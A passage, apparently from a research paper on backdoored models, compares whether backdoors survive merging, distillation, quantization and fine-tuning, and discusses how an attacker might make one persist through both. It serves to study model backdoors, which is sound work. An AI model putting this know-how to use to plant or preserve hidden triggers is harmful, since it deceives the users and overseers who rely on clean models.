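| Merging | the shared weights and part of the model's own changes | the proportion of clean models |
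| Distillation | only its outputs | the absence of the trigger from the data |

Quantization and simple averaging involve no training, so the first-order formula for clean gradients does not apply to them. Whether a backdoor survives depends on how large its effect is compared with the rounding error from quantization or the dilution from averaging. Stronger backdoors should survive both better, much as they do in fine-tuning.

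In distillation, by contrast, even a very strong backdoor can disappear if it doesn't affect the teacher's outputs on clean inputs. This may make it hard for an attacker to build a backdoor that survives both distillation and fine-tuning. In the toy classifier, a backdoor that interferes with clean inputs fades sooner under fine-tuning, but Wang and Zhao's results suggest that some interference helps it pass to a student. The attacker may be able to avoid this conflict, since Jin and colleagues argue that sharing features with the clean task helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and distilling the same backdoored models would show whether the backdoors that survive one tend to survive the other.
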